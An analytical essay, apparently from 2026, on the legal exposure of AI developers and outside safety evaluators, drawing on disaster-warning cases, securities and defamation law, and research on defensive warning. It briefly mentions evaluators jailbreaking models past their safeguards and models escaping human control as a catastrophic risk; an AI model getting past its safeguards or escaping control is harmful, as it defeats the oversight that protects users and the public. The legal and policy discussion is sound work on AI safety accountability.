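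Evidence rules give the company some protection. Messages sent to its lawyers mainly to obtain legal advice are privileged, though the facts in them are not. Copying a lawyer into a safety discussion does not make the discussion privileged. Later improvements are also inadmissible as proof of earlier negligence, so OpenAI's stronger safeguards since the shooting should not count against it. Similarly, the Tokyo High Court refused to judge Japan's volcanologists by criteria they had revised after the eruption.

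A warning also proves less than a jury may think. A good safety team should raise many concerns that come to nothing, so after a disaster a company will always have some document that looks prophetic. A fair court would want to know how many similar recommendations the team made that year and what happened to them. Managers would have to explain why they rejected this referral if it was the only one they rejected out of five, but the rejection would be much weaker evidence if the investigators had recommended five thousand. A record of why managers disagreed would help the company more than no record, although some lawyers may advise staff to write less.

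### False statements about safety

A company can also be liable for what it tells the public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

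The statute would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which involved a lone gunman and about thirty victims. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through means such as biological weapons or a model escaping control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar in scope. It also prohibits misleading safety statements, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

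Securities claims involve larger sums. Investors who sue for fraud must prove that the company made a materially false or misleading statement knowingly or recklessly. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence counts only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A stricter rule applies to the registration statement, or S-1, that a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue over a material error in it without proving intent to deceive. The company has almost no defence, but directors can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

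In its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, the kind of statement that could matter for liability. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also thought the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

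None of this shows that the filing is misleading, because METR's estimate concerns the pace of progress, which the filing also cites. But if the share price later collapsed over a safety failure, investors' lawyers would ask for the internal evidence that METR saw and Anthropic redacted, and look for signs that current models had already crossed the threshold. A statute normally protects companies from liability for honest predictions accompanied by warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings.

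Much would depend on *Omnicare* (2015), in which the Supreme Court explained that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut its apparent basis. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful when its lawyers have advised the opposite. It added that a company need not mention a single junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved the conduct. Leaving out one researcher's doubts would therefore not make a lab's safety claim misleading, but leaving out the considered view of the whole safety team might.

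An evaluator should also be careful about being named in such a document. Shareholders can sue an expert over any part of a registration statement that the expert consented to be named as having prepared or certified. Investors who had only read the evaluator's report online would probably have no such claim.

### Europe's rules on disclosing evidence

European claimants have usually had more trouble than Americans obtaining a company's internal documents. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, changes this for products placed on the market after that date. It also holds manufacturers liable for defective products, including AI systems, without proof of carelessness.

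Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

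Claimants would probably seek such an order for a safety team's test results. Those results could also defeat the "development risk" defence, which excuses a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A company could hardly use that defence if its own staff had found the problem. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It would not cover a failure to call the police on its own, because that is a fault in the company's conduct, not its product. A European family in the position of those in Tumbler Ridge would therefore have to base its claim on the chatbot's replies.

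### The Fukushima executives

Japanese courts have considered what managers must do with a warning that rests on disputed science. In 2002, a government panel concluded that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, and put the chance of one along the trench at about 20 per cent in 30 years. In 2008, engineers used this assessment to calculate that waves of up to 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which stood about 10 metres above the sea. Sakae Muto, a senior manager at the plant's owner, TEPCO, decided to have a civil engineering society study the question before the company built anything. TEPCO had built no new defences when the tsunami of March 2011 flooded the reactors.

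Public prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a panel of citizens overruled them. Muto and two other executives stood trial for professional negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mostly hospital patients who died after the evacuation. The trial court acquitted all three in 2019. The Supreme Court upheld two of the acquittals in March 2025, by which time the third executive had died. The judges did not think the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to have led the executives to foresee a wave above 10 metres and shut the plant.

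Shareholders had meanwhile sued former executives on TEPCO's behalf. In 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The court considered the assessment credible and thought making the buildings watertight might have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court reversed that judgment in June 2025, again on the ground that the assessment did not give the executives enough reason to act.

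The courts disagreed partly about the science and partly about which precaution to consider. Shutting a nuclear plant is very expensive, so the criminal judges understandably wanted strong evidence before requiring it. Watertight doors cost far less, so a manager should need less certainty before fitting them. The 2025 rulings are too lenient on managers if they mean that a contested warning justifies doing nothing while a study continues for years.

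Unlike TEPCO, OpenAI could have taken a precaution at almost no expense by calling the police about Van Rootselaar, though the call could have harmed her if she had been innocent. Executives deciding whether to withdraw a profitable model because of a disputed test would be closer to TEPCO's position. The Fukushima rulings would help them less if they could have blocked only the dangerous kind of request while they investigated.

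## What legal risks come with raising an alarm?

Forecasters have lost their jobs and faced criminal investigation for warning of disasters that did not happen, though courts have seldom punished them. No AI developer appears to have sued an outside evaluator for publishing an alarming finding, but several laws would let a developer try, and some of them apply even if the finding is true.

### Giuliani and the Italian false-alarm offence

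In Italy it is an offence to alarm the authorities by announcing a disaster or danger that does not exist. The penalty is up to six months' detention or a small fine. In a phone call on 12 March 2009, weeks before the L'Aquila earthquake, an official told Guido Bertolaso, the head of civil protection, that Giampaolo Giuliani was again forecasting a devastating earthquake. Giuliani was an amateur who made predictions from radon gas. Bertolaso talked of reporting Giuliani for this offence, according to the transcript in l'Unità's *Per ripicca Bertolaso decise di sottovalutare il terremoto* (2010).

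Giuliani allegedly predicted an earthquake at Sulmona, about 50 kilometres from L'Aquila. Blitz Quotidiano reports that he came under investigation eight days before the L'Aquila earthquake and received a formal warning to stop or face arrest.

A judge in Sulmona later closed the case at the prosecutor's request. Blitz Quotidiano quotes Giuliani's lawyer, Claudio Verini, as saying that the judge could not call the danger "nonexistent", which the offence requires it to be, because of the radon and the tremors. Giuliani denied ever announcing a destructive earthquake in Sulmona.

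The decision did not show that Giuliani's method worked. Radon sometimes rises before an earthquake, but nobody has shown that it can predict one, and no destructive earthquake struck Sulmona that week. The judge's reading of the offence still seems right. Abruzzo is always in some danger from earthquakes, so a forecaster who gets the time and place wrong has not invented the danger. Read this way, the offence covers a fake bomb threat but hardly ever a scientific forecast. The decision came too late to help Giuliani, who had spent the week before the L'Aquila earthquake under threat of arrest.

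A false alarm that injures someone could lead to more serious charges. Valbonesi's *Between Necessity and Legal Responsibility* considers systems that detect an earthquake as it begins and send an alert seconds before strong shaking arrives. She expects that Italian prosecutors could charge scientists and officials with manslaughter or negligent injury if a mistaken alert causes harm. In her view, the people behind an alert that tells residents to take cover are not always responsible for what follows, because the residents decide what to do. If the alert stops a train automatically, those who processed the data are fully responsible for their mistakes. A disclaimer would not excuse bad data or poorly maintained equipment, but a written protocol would give the scientist and the judge the same standard to apply.

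An AI evaluator's false report of a dangerous fault could cause similar harm if, for example, a hospital's software switched off a diagnostic model as soon as the report appeared.

### The Hungarian dismissals

Hungary celebrates its national holiday on 20 August with fireworks over the Danube, and in 2006 a storm killed several people at the event. On the morning of the 2022 celebration, the national weather service forecast a 75 to 80 per cent chance of rain or downpours at around nine in the evening. Transitions' *The Consequences of Getting the Weather Wrong* explains that a government task force, not the forecasters, postponed the display, and that the storm missed Budapest.

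The weather service said that the least likely of its scenarios had happened and that uncertainty was "unfortunately part of our profession", according to XpatLoop's *Controversy Over Sacked Weather Service Bosses Continues* (2022). Pro-government media attacked the service anyway. On 22 August the technology minister, László Palkovics, dismissed its president, Kornélia Radics, and her deputy, Gyula Horváth. VOA (2022) reported that he gave no reason. The government later spoke of incompetence.

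One dry evening is weak evidence of incompetence, because a good forecaster who gives a 75 to 80 per cent chance of rain on ten evenings should expect about two to stay dry. Horváth was on a three-week holiday when the service made the forecast, and he lost his job the day he returned.

He returned to the service on 1 October as chief adviser to the president, although the service had no president at the time, and was doing much the same work as before, according to Telex's *Hungary's top meteorologist, dismissed after canceled fireworks called back* (2022). Radics did not return to her post. She joined the World Meteorological Organization in 2023, and WMO's *Kornélia Radics* describes her as leading its activities in Europe, the South Caucasus and the Middle East. Both continued their careers, but the minister had been able to remove them without proving that anyone was careless.

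### The Rio forecaster

On 31 December 2001, the meteorologist Luis Austin saw storm cells north and south of Rio de Janeiro and told residents to stay at home and avoid the beaches. The wind carried the storm out to sea, and the night was clear. Rio's mayor, Cesar Maia, had predicted a crowd of 2 to 2.5 million at Copacabana and blamed Austin when only 1.5 to 2 million came.

The mayor's chief prosecutor, Alberto Guimaraes, threatened to charge Austin with "sounding a false alarm", which carried up to six months in prison. He said he would do so if an investigation showed that the forecast was deliberately bad, according to ABC News' *Don't Blame Me, Says Rio Weatherman* (2002). Austin threatened to sue for damage to his reputation. There is no sign that either case went ahead. Klein and Pielke, writing later that year, mention only that the authorities had considered a charge.

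A charge would probably have failed, because Austin had seen real storms and had no evident reason to lie. But it is easy to see why the mayor blamed him, since people had lost business and nobody could point to anyone the warning had saved. The same was true at Mammoth Lakes after the volcano notice.

### What an AI developer could sue for

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model broke into 12 of 30 practice networks and that the developer hid this from its customers. A large customer then cancels its contract. In the United States, the developer could consider six kinds of claim.

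| Claim | What the developer must show | Does it fail if the finding is true? |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false factual statement about the company, made with fault, that harmed its reputation | Yes |
| Trade libel | A false statement about its product, made with malice, that caused a specific financial loss | Yes |
| Breach of confidentiality | The evaluator disclosed something it had agreed to keep secret | No |
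| Breach of terms of service | The evaluator used the model in a way the terms forbid | No |
| Unauthorised computer access | The evaluator entered a system, or part of one, without permission | No |
| Copyright circumvention | The evaluator bypassed a technical lock on a copyrighted work, such as software | No |

The company could sue for defamation over the accusation that it hid something, which concerns its honesty, and for trade libel over the statement about the number of networks, which concerns its product.

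### Defamation and trade libel

A large AI developer would probably count as a public figure in a debate about the safety of its models. If so, it could win a defamation suit in the United States only by proving "actual malice", which means that the evaluator knew the statement was false or published it despite serious doubts about its truth.

The Supreme Court applied this rule to a product tester in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). A magazine had written that the sound of instruments played through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers and awarded Bose about $115,000. Fourteen years after the review was published, the Supreme Court ruled for the magazine. It accepted that the description was inaccurate but held that a badly chosen phrase did not prove malice.

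Suzuki had more success in its lawsuit against the same publisher. In 1988 the magazine reported that the Samurai, a small off-road vehicle made by Suzuki, could tip over in a sudden turn. Suzuki had evidence that the Samurai had passed the usual test, and that staff had then changed the course and kept driving until it tipped. A federal appeals court held that a jury could infer from this that the testers had rigged the result. The parties settled in 2004, and the publisher paid nothing.

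The Suzuki case should worry AI evaluators more than *Bose* should, because evaluators, like the car testers in that case, change a test until it produces a failure. That is good practice when the aim is to find the worst a model can do, but the report is misleading if it leaves out how hard the evaluator had to try. An evaluator that broke a model's safeguards on its four-hundredth attempt can safely publish the result if it also publishes the number of attempts.

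Opinions are also protected, provided they do not imply false facts. If an evaluator publishes test results and concludes that "this model is too dangerous to release", readers can judge whether the conclusion follows. Courts extend similar protection to scientific disputes. In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), a maker of a lung treatment for premature babies sued over a journal article that reported lower death rates with a rival's product. The appeals court rejected the claim. It reasoned that scientists should settle open scientific questions, as long as the authors had not faked their data and had described their methods accurately.

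The article in *ONY* was peer-reviewed, but many AI evaluations first appear on the evaluator's own website, and a court might give those less deference. Still, the reasoning in *ONY* depends mainly on honest data and disclosed methods, and an evaluator can provide both without publishing in a journal.

For trade libel, the developer must also prove the specific loss. The cancelled contract might be enough if the customer said why it left. A fall in general sales would be much harder to attribute to one report. Klein and Pielke note that in the orange juice traders' case against the forecasting firm Freese-Notis, the judge also doubted that the firm alone could have created a market scare. The traders themselves conceded that it was the government's public forecasts that moved prices.

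English law is less protective because the defendant usually has to prove that a defamatory statement was true. But a company that sues must first show serious financial loss, and in 2013 Parliament added defences for publication in the public interest and for peer-reviewed science. Parliament acted after the British Chiropractic Association sued the science writer Simon Singh for saying it promoted "bogus" treatments. The association dropped the case in 2010, after Singh had spent two years defending himself.

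### Early dismissal under anti-SLAPP statutes

Both Singh and the publisher in *Bose* avoided paying damages, but only after long court cases. A company can therefore use a weak claim to punish a critic with legal costs. Americans call such a case a SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", and most US states have an anti-SLAPP law to stop it early.

Under California's statute, the evaluator would first have to show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The developer would then have to produce enough evidence to show it could win. Demands for documents and testimony normally stop in the meantime, which saves most of the expense. If the developer fails, the court strikes the claim and orders the developer to pay the evaluator's legal fees.

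These statutes vary by state, there is no general federal version, and federal courts disagree on whether to apply the state ones. A developer with a choice of courts might sue where the protection is weakest.

California's anti-SLAPP statute protected the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, in 2024. It had published reports on hate speech on X, Elon Musk's social network, and advertisers had left. X sued for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising, but not for defamation. It alleged that the researchers had breached its terms by collecting posts and had used someone else's login to reach other data. The judge dismissed the suit, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". In his view, a company could not avoid the strict rules of defamation law by presenting its claim as a contract claim and seeking damages for bad publicity. X appealed.

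### Confidentiality, terms of service and computer access

An evaluator that has signed an agreement is in a weaker position than those researchers, because it made a specific promise in return for access. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a source from suing newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then printed his name, even though the story was true. Transluce's agreement forbids it from publishing results about OpenAI's internal models. If it published one anyway, the accuracy of the result would not be a defence.

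If an evaluator has promised confidentiality, the developer can also seek a court order to stop publication, which courts almost never grant in defamation cases. A judge might refuse to enforce the promise if lives were at stake, but the evaluator could not count on that.

People who test a public model through an ordinary account have usually accepted its terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside research. The terms did not allow researchers to "jailbreak" a model (trick it past its safeguards), even to assess a threat to national security. Some companies suspended researchers who reported flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish such work done in good faith.

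A developer would struggle to win much money for a breach of terms, since it would have to prove that the forbidden prompts caused it financial losses. Computer-access law poses a more serious risk because it includes criminal penalties. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed authorised access merely by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. An evaluator who types strange prompts into their own account is therefore probably safe under the Act. One who opens a new account after a ban is at greater risk, because in 2016 an appeals court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook's systems after Facebook had told it to stop.

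Copyright law forbids bypassing technical locks on protected works. Researchers asked for an exemption for AI safety work, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024, reasoning that their obstacles were account bans and terms of service, not this law. That reasoning was sound, but the decision left researchers without a clear answer on which methods count as bypassing a lock.

### Threats so far

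Most of the threats on record involve work only loosely related to AI evaluation. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, asked volunteers to install a browser tool that recorded what Instagram's algorithm showed them. AlgorithmWatch ended the project in 2021 and said that Facebook had threatened it. Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it had raised concerns about its terms of service and users' privacy.

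In 2024, while defending a copyright suit, OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of paying someone to "hack" ChatGPT, by which it meant prompting the model to reproduce the paper's articles. OpenAI did not sue the newspaper over this. A year later, during its litigation with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, saying it wanted to know who was funding them.

None of these episodes involved a developer suing over a safety test. This could mean that evaluators have little to fear, but it could also mean that they keep to their agreements or drop findings after receiving lawyers' letters, which rarely become public.

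### Pressure without a lawsuit

A developer that dislikes a report needs no reason to end the evaluator's access or hire someone else next time, and the evaluator would have trouble proving that its findings were the cause.

Employees face the same kind of pressure. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

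A finding might also lead a government to restrict a model, which could hurt the developer far more than bad publicity would and make it warier of inviting evaluators. No government is known to have punished an outside evaluator for a finding, but the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Free Press Journal's *AI Rivals Unite* reports that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Anthropic's legal challenge, warning that the decision could chill debate about AI's risks. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law.

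The dispute was about a company's conditions for selling its product, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a test result. An evaluator that depends on government contracts might still take it as a warning.

### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They allege an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, and want to represent subscribers nationwide.

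American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on an unreasonable restraint of trade, so the claimants have to show that a set of public statements amounts to an agreement. The claimants also cite a July statement by AI company employees, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

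The claimants could present two remarks by the executives as an invitation and an acceptance. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin the work. But Altman may have meant work that OpenAI would do alone, and agreeing that everyone should slow down is different from promising to delay a particular model.

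If the claimants proved an agreement, the danger of AI might not excuse it. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its rule against competing on price by telling the Supreme Court that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that Congress had chosen competition, and that private groups could not justify restricting it by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. A narrow agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend than one on how fast to build them.

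The suit uses warnings mainly as evidence of a deal, so it poses little risk to an evaluator that publishes its own conclusions. An evaluator does not compete with the companies it tests, and it may tell all of them to stop. It would face more legal risk if it passed messages between them, such as by telling one developer that another would delay its release if the first did the same. METR has worked with four rival developers on a single report, and the risk in such work depends partly on which developers see each other's plans.

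### Lawsuits or lost access?

Fear of losing business probably deters evaluators that work inside AI companies more than fear of being sued. Suppose a report carries a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $2 million to defend, and a 10 per cent chance of losing $200,000 of work from the developer. The expected cost of each is $20,000. Losing the work is the greater worry if the work is worth more than $200,000 or the chance of losing it is higher than 10 per cent.

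The comparison changes for a small organisation that one lawsuit could bankrupt, because the average outcome matters far less to it than the worst case. It also changes for academics who test models that anyone can download. A developer cannot take back a model that is already on a university's computers, so the main pressure it can still apply is legal, and defamation law protects careful academics well.

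Embedded evaluators face both pressures through the access agreement, which sets out what they may not publish and eventually expires. To enforce the secrecy terms, a developer would have to go to court and prove a breach. But it could get rid of an evaluator whose accurate warnings had become inconvenient by letting the agreement expire. Like the Hungarian minister, it would not need to prove a mistake.

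## Does fear of liability change what experts report?

Research on flood forecasters, credit-rating agencies, auditors and doctors suggests that experts warn more readily, or take more precautions, when a mistake could lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. The findings conflict on whether this makes anyone safer. No published study appears to have measured the effect on AI evaluators, so any conclusion about them depends on comparisons with other professions and on what evaluators and developers have published.

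### When a warning is worth giving

Suppose an expert puts the probability of harm at p. A false alarm costs F, a missed alarm costs M, and a warning would prevent the harm. If the expert warns, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because the warning is wasted only if the danger never appears. If the expert stays quiet, the expected cost is p × M. Warning is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

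p > F / (F + M)

The probability at which an expert should warn depends only on how bad a missed alarm is relative to a false one. If a missed alarm is nine times as bad, the expert should warn whenever the probability of harm is above 1/10. Lawsuits move that threshold by making one of the two errors worse for the expert.

| Situation | F | M | Warn when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
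| No lawsuits | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Lawsuits over missed alarms | 1 | 20 | About 5% |
| Lawsuits over false alarms | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Lawsuits over both | 3 | 20 | About 13% |

A forecaster who sees a 7 per cent chance of a deadly flood would warn in the second situation but not in the first. One who sees a 15 per cent chance would warn in the first but not in the third.

Whether the change is good depends on whose losses the expert was weighing. If the public loses 1 from a false alarm and 9 from a missed one, and the expert was weighing those losses, then 10 per cent is the right threshold and lawsuits over either error would move the expert away from it. But experts do not bear the victims' losses. An official whose career would suffer only three times as much from a missed alarm as from a false one has a threshold of 25 per cent, which is too high for the public. Liability that raised this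 official's M from 3 to 9 would lower the threshold to the correct 10 per cent.

In principle, negligence law should not push careful experts any further than that, because it does not hold them liable for missed alarms. But judges know the outcome when they rule, and even a successful defence can take years, as it did for the six scientists acquitted over L'Aquila. An expert's private M therefore includes the harm of being wrongly blamed.

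### Wording, scope and silence

The formula treats a warning as a yes-or-no choice, but experts also choose how to word it. Readers learn almost nothing from "We cannot rule out an eruption", because it is true whether the chance is one in a thousand or four in ten. An expert who writes it can cite it if the volcano erupts and can't be accused of a false alarm if it doesn't.

Experts can also narrow the question they answer, or decline to answer at all. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood uses "abstinence" to mean refusing to provide a service that attracts blame, and "protocolisation" to mean following the rule book for protection.

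The formula also treats p as fixed, but an expert who collects better evidence can move p towards zero or 100 per cent and make fewer errors of both kinds. Liability may encourage or discourage that work, and much of the disagreement about AI developers is over which it does.

### Italian flood alerts

The share of Italy's flood and landslide alerts that were false alarms rose from 37 to 65 per cent between 2006 and 2009. Scolobig takes these figures from Altamura and colleagues, who attribute the rise mainly to the growing number of prosecutions rather than the weather. On this account, emergency managers stopped using their own judgment and issued an alert whenever conditions passed an automatic threshold. If the number of correct alerts stayed the same, the number of false ones more than tripled.

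This is the best-known evidence of defensive warning, but it is fairly weak. The L'Aquila verdicts cannot explain the rise, because the first came in 2012. Earlier cases, such as the one over the Vibo Valentia flood, might explain it, but the evidence has no comparison group of forecasters who faced no prosecutions. Italy was also still opening regional warning centres in those years, which could have changed the alerts.

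The figures also leave out missed alarms. A false-alarm rate of 65 per cent doesn't by itself show poor judgment, because a forecaster who is right to warn at any chance above 10 per cent should expect most alerts to be false. If the average alert concerned a 35 per cent chance of flooding, 65 per cent of alerts would be false even with perfect judgment. So the rise suggests that practice changed, but doesn't show that it was worse in 2009 than in 2006. The main reason to think it was worse is that people respond less to warnings after several false ones, as Scolobig notes, and this effect grows with each alert.

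More recent Italian work makes the same argument. CIMA Research Foundation's *Natural disasters and criminal liability* introduces a 2026 book on prosecutions and "just culture", an approach that puts learning from mistakes ahead of finding someone to blame. It warns that fear of prosecution can lead civil protection staff to favour "extremely precautionary scenarios". The book does not independently confirm the earlier figures, because Marco Altamura, who contributed to it, and Luca Ferraris, who co-edited it, both helped write the 2011 paper those figures come from.

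Court rulings may also have improved Italian practice. *Civil Protection and responsibility* describes how CIMA Research Foundation studied the most important judgments with regional warning centres and environmental agencies, which then revised their procedures to match. The revisions could have improved forecasting or only legal protection. For example, having a second forecaster check the radar may catch a storm, whereas requiring an alert whenever a threshold is crossed mostly protects whoever signs it. The foundation does not say whether forecasters missed fewer floods under the revised procedures.

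### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies had given top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, and in July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which made the agencies easier to sue.

Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings*, compared American corporate bond ratings before and after the Act, from 2006 to 2012. After allowing for the companies' finances, they found that rating agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings after the Act, and that their downgrades were less informative to investors. They found no sign that ratings had become more accurate.

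The finding about false warnings is weaker evidence than it seems. Dimitrov and colleagues counted a warning as false if a bond rated below investment grade did not default within a year. The great majority of such bonds do not default in any given year, so an agency that lowers its ratings will almost automatically produce more "false warnings". Investors' weaker reaction to downgrades is better evidence, because they have money at stake in judging the ratings.

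Fear of lawsuits may not have been the cause either. The Act covered all the agencies at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison, and the crisis had just damaged their reputations. The effects were stronger in industries where the third agency, Fitch, had a small market share, and where Moody's and Standard & Poor's therefore had more reputation to protect. Dimitrov and colleagues explain their results by the agencies' concern for their reputations, which the new legal risks gave them more reason to protect. Ed deHaan (2017), however, found in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis, even though investors relied on them less.

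The evidence that liability led the rating agencies to stay silent is much clearer. Congress wanted more careful ratings in registration statements, so in Dodd-Frank it ended an exemption that had let companies quote a rating there without exposing the agency to liability as a named expert. The large agencies responded by refusing to let companies quote them. Securities rules at the time required sellers of bonds backed by car loans and similar debts to disclose ratings, so new public sales stalled until the regulator's staff waived the requirement and allowed sales without ratings in the documents. An AI evaluator could likewise refuse to be named in a developer's share offering.

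### Auditors' warnings about failing companies

When auditors seriously doubt that a company can survive the next year, they add a "going-concern" warning to their report. A mistaken warning can frighten off the company's lenders and lose the auditor a client, while failing to warn can lead investors to sue. In American studies, roughly half of the companies that went bankrupt had received no warning the year before, and most companies that received one survived the year.

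In 1995 Congress made it harder to sue auditors for securities fraud. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, compared companies that went bankrupt before and after the change and found that auditors were less likely to have warned about the later ones. The formula predicts this when M falls. All of these companies failed, so every case without a warning was a missed alarm.

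A sample of bankrupt companies cannot show how many false alarms the old rules caused among companies that survived. The economy was also booming in the late 1990s, and companies that failed then may have looked healthier beforehand.

Comparing states in the same years avoids the problem of the boom. Some states follow Judge Cardozo's *Ultramares* decision, which protects auditors from most negligence claims by outsiders, while others let more outsiders sue. Divya Anantharaman, Jeffrey Pittman and Nader Wans found in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2016) that auditors were more likely to warn about financially distressed clients in states where outsiders could sue more easily. The states differ in other ways too, but two studies with different designs now have consistent results.

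Steven Kaplan and David Williams (2013) found in *Do Going Concern Audit Reports Protect Auditors from Litigation?* that investors were less likely to sue an auditor who had issued a going-concern warning. Auditors can also protect themselves by resigning. Jagan Krishnan and Jayanthi Krishnan (1997) found in *Litigation Risk and Auditor Resignations* that auditors were more likely to resign from clients with a high risk of litigation. An AI evaluator that behaved this way would turn down the most dangerous models, which most need outside testing.

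### Doctors who cannot be sued

Defensive medicine means tests and treatments that a doctor orders mainly to avoid a lawsuit. It is hard to measure because nearly every doctor can be sued and few will admit that a scan was unnecessary. In *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied an exception. American service members treated in military hospitals could not sue over careless treatment, but their relatives in the same hospitals could, and so could anyone treated in a civilian hospital. The government had also closed some military hospitals, so patients moved to civilian ones for reasons unrelated to their health.

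Using these differences, Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. They call the evidence suggestive. Service members are mostly young and fit, so careless treatment may do them less visible damage. When a service member's relative won a claim, the government paid the damages, not the doctor. The comparison within military hospitals therefore shows how doctors respond when their employer can be sued, and the effect of personal liability might be larger.

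Other evidence suggests that liability makes hospitals safer. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) studied five states that capped some malpractice damages in the mid-2000s. After the caps, preventable complications became more common in those states' hospitals, relative to hospitals in states that made no such change.

Both findings could be true if lawsuits lead to some wasted scans and some useful precautions, such as better infection control. Frakes and Gruber could have detected the waste among healthy soldiers, while Zabinski and Black could have detected the loss of precautions among ordinary patients.

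American anaesthetists used lawsuits to learn from their mistakes. In the mid-1980s their professional society began collecting insurers' files on closed malpractice claims, which gave it a record of failures that no single hospital could have assembled. Reviewers of more than 1,000 of these claims judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. The profession adopted monitoring standards in the same period, and both deaths and insurance premiums fell. Monitoring equipment was improving anyway, so the lawsuits don't explain all of the improvement.

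Fear of lawsuits gives doctors a reason to test too much, but it could discourage AI developers from testing enough. A doctor who orders another scan is protected whatever it shows, because a clear result justifies sending the patient home and a bad one leads to treatment. A developer that runs another test and gets a bad result has created evidence against itself, and may have to delay a profitable model.

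### Would lawsuits stop developers from looking?

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that fear of liability could discourage companies from looking for dangers in their own products. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look, since bad findings put off customers and attract regulators, and the prospect of a lawsuit adds another. A record of thorough testing may help a company prove that it was careful, but it may also help a claimant prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew about the risk. Proof of knowledge can lead to punitive damages.

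Makers of toxic chemicals and other dangerous products face the same temptation, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse in AI for two reasons. First, regulators in many other industries can order tests or punish companies that hide dangers, while AI developers face far less regulation of this kind. Second, outsiders depend on AI developers to discover the risks, because most of the expertise and information is inside the companies. Some of the most serious risks, such as models escaping human control, are also the least understood.

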